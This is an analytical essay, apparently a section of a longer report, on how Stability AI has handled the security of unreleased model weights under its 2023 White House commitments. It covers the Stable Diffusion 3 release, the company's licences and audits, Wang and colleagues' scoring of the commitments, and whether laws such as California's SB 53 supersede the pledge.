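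Stable Diffusion 3, the main successor to SDXL, came out in stages. Stability AI called it "forthcoming" in March 2024. According to MSPoweruser's *Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, developers could use it through the API a couple of months before anyone could download it. On 3 June, Christian Laforte, then co-chief executive, announced a release date for the weights, and The Decoder (2024) reported that they were on Hugging Face on 12 June.

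This release included only Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has 2 billion parameters. *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* directed people who wanted to try the Large and Ultra versions to Stability AI's Stable Assistant chatbot and a service on Discord.

The pledge therefore stopped covering Medium's weights on 12 June but still covered Large's and Ultra's, assuming those models were better than SDXL. The largest Stable Diffusion 3 model had about 8 billion parameters, or about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a thief could have copied it over a home connection in under an hour.

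Several other organisations worked with Stable Diffusion 3 around the time of its release. A British police unit tested it before release to see whether it could make images of child abuse. Nvidia and AMD adapted the Medium version to their chips, and Fireworks AI ran it for the API. Wang and colleagues also cite a deal that put Stability AI's top image models on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

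The police testing and the work with chip makers and Fireworks could each have put copies of the weights outside the company, although the police may have needed only the API. Stability AI described these arrangements without saying who received weights before release or what security terms they accepted. Those terms would be useful evidence because the company's earlier leaks most likely came through people who were authorized to have the files.

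The June licences were also a change from OpenRAIL-M, which had let businesses use the earlier models for free. Anyone could download Medium for non-commercial research, but commercial users had to pay. The Creator licence started at $20 a month and covered companies with less than $1 million in yearly revenue, less than $1 million in outside investment and fewer than 1 million monthly users. Anyone over any of these limits needed an Enterprise licence. By 5 July the company had switched to its Community License and was asking only large-scale commercial users to arrange a separate licence.

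Charging large customers gave Stability AI more reason to treat its weights as valuable property, because a leak would now let some potential customers avoid paying. Most large firms, however, would probably not build a product on a stolen file.

In October 2024, Stability AI went back to publishing its best image model. In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, the company called the new series "our most powerful models yet" and admitted that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had not fully met its standards. It published the weights of the Large and Large Turbo versions under its Community License on the day it announced them. According to the European Open Source AI Index, users must give contact details and accept the licence before downloading Large.

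Money probably explains some of this wavering. *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) reported that six weeks after Stability AI signed the pledge, the investment firm Coatue called for Mostaque to step down and for the company to explore a sale. Mostaque resigned in March 2024. A former employee told the reporters that for a long time the company had been "giving these models away for free" and looking for revenue elsewhere. After the resignation, a spokesperson said the company was focusing on commercialising its models, including through memberships, its API and customisation for clients.

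Another former employee described a business with "no structure in place", where staff in the London office might work on marketing one day and something completely different another day. Many colleagues worked remotely. These complaints were about management and mostly concerned the period before the pledge. But a company that wants to give access only to people whose jobs require it has to know what everyone's job is, and Stability AI seems to have started with poorly defined roles.

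Stability AI continued to offer both hosted and open models. In its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, the company said that it labelled images, video and some audio from its API as AI-generated, but had not built labelling into its openly released models. It later introduced Stable Audio 2.5, advertised as built for "enterprise sound production". On its *Stable Safety* page in November 2026, the company still described its approach as "open-first" and stated that it releases its models along with their parameters. That claim is broader than its record, since it had withheld Stable Diffusion 1.6 and had offered Stable Diffusion 3 Large without publishing it alongside Medium.

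### What it has disclosed about security

After Stable Diffusion 3.5 came out, Stability AI announced that it had completed two audits, SOC 2 Type II and SOC 3. SOC 2 is a common standard for companies that handle other people's information. An outside auditor examines the company's controls for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type II audit tests how well those controls work over a period of time instead of on a single day. A SOC 3 report summarizes the audit for the public.

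Stability AI aimed the announcement at business customers worried about their own artwork, brand materials and content libraries, and did not mention model weights. The audit may still be relevant to weights if the company keeps customer files and unreleased weights on the same systems, since the same login checks and access records could protect both. But a SOC 2 audit covers the systems the company puts forward, which may not include the machines its researchers use for training. The company makes both reports available through its Trust Center, and the full SOC 2 report should show which systems the auditor examined.

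The transparency report is meant to show Stability AI's progress on child safety. The company promised in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* to publish one every year from 2025. The first covers how it filters training data, moderates its services and tests its models. The company said it had tested all its generative models to see whether they could make child abuse material and had found no problems. It had also sent 13 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that passes such cases to the police.

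The report has no section on theft or insider threats and mentions no leak of weights. This is only weak evidence that no leak occurred, because the company was not reporting on security.

In submissions to the US government, Stability AI mostly discussed security as a benefit for its customers. It told the Senate and NTIA that an organisation can run an open model on its own machines without sharing confidential data with a supplier or giving up control of its own version's parameters. This is a good argument for hospitals and banks to use open models, but it is unrelated to how Stability AI protects a model it hasn't released.

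Stability AI came closest to discussing the security of unreleased weights in its comments to NTIA. It argued that if regulators were worried about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, distinguishing between open and closed models might not help them much, because "a single instance of theft or misuse could pose an unacceptable risk". It said they might do better to focus on any weights without "heightened security controls", including those of closed models that companies use internally. This is a fair point, and it applies to Stability AI's own unreleased models, though probably less strongly to image generators. The company did not say what controls those models had.

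It also noted that models sometimes spread further than their developers intend, citing a language model that leaked beyond its intended research community. It didn't mention that its own SDXL 0.9 had leaked eight months earlier.

NIST, the US standards agency, received a separate submission from Stability AI on 2 February 2024. Wang and colleagues used it as evidence of the company's work on labelling AI-generated media. They also used Stability AI's Senate statement and safety page, but found nothing about weight security.

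### How Wang and colleagues scored the company

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough public check of the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023, plus Apple, which signed in July 2024. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, which they searched for by hand and with Perplexity, an AI search service. Two team members independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. The two agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest.

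Stability AI met 11 of the 30 indicators (36.7%), compared with an average of 52%. Four other companies scored the same, and only Apple scored lower. Stability AI got credit for, among other things, taking part in a public event where outsiders tried to make AI models misbehave, labelling images from its API and describing the limits of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Stability AI met none of the three indicators on weight security, which covered controls on the weights themselves, a programme to detect insider threats and limits on staff access. Wang and colleagues wrote "No relevant evidence found" next to each one.

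Companies scored an average of 17% on this commitment, the lowest average of the eight commitments, and 11 companies got zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each met one. Only Anthropic had disclosed an insider threat programme.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company with excellent protection would get zero if it never wrote about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, since the companies never promised to report on weight security. The SOC 2 audit would not have improved Stability AI's score, because general cloud security earned no credit.

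Stability AI's zero is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model. The weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 had been public for about two months by the cut-off date, so they no longer needed protecting. But publishing the weights doesn't fully explain the score. Stability AI could have described how it guarded them before release. Microsoft met two of the indicators even though it also made the weights of its flagship, Phi-4, available for download, and Adobe got zero for Firefly Image 3, a model it keeps on its own servers.

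Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them, and that governments tailor them to each company's role. They note that weight security makes little sense for companies that largely don't develop models. Stability AI does develop models but usually publishes their weights, so a commitment tailored to it could specify which checkpoints it must protect and until when, and what it may share with testers and hosting partners before release.

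Wang and colleagues also recommend that the public be able to verify what companies have done, for example through a report six months after signing. They accept that complete openness about security measures could help attackers, but argue that most companies could disclose more without weakening their security, since at least one company had met each of the three indicators.

Stability AI could disclose basic facts about its security without telling a thief much, such as whether it has an insider threat programme or requires outside partners to run unreleased models on its servers. It could add a page on these measures to the transparency report it already publishes. Outsiders would find it harder to verify that the measures work, because a programme the company describes may barely function. An outside audit that covered the storage of unreleased weights would be much better evidence.

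### Whether the pledge still applies

The companies meant to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but they didn't specify which country's regulations would count, or whether the regulations had to apply to the company in question. Whether Stability AI's commitments are still in effect depends on both points.

In its comments to NTIA, the company described two sets of rules as they stood in March 2024. A US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's AI Act set notification and testing duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations and any others the European Commission considered a systemic risk. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the companies' own promises remained in place.

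California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relates more closely to the pledge because it requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights. Like the old executive order, it applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027.

Stability AI's image models very probably fall below these thresholds. Training the first Stable Diffusion took 150,000 chip-hours on A100s. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second at the precision usual for training, so the total was at most about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. A model would need about 60 times as much computing to reach the EU threshold and about 600 times as much to reach the Californian one. Later models were larger, but an increase of that size would be surprising given Stability AI's resources.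 The European Commission could still designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk, though an image generator is an unlikely candidate.

If these laws don't cover Stability AI, the most natural reading is that its pledge still applies, because a law that leaves a company out doesn't replace that company's promise. One could argue that SB 53 ended the commitments for every signatory by regulating the same issue, but it would be odd if California's regulation of larger developers freed smaller ones from their promises.

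Stability AI repeatedly cited the White House commitments in late 2023 and early 2024. In November 2026, its safety page listed several child-safety partnerships but did not mention the commitments.
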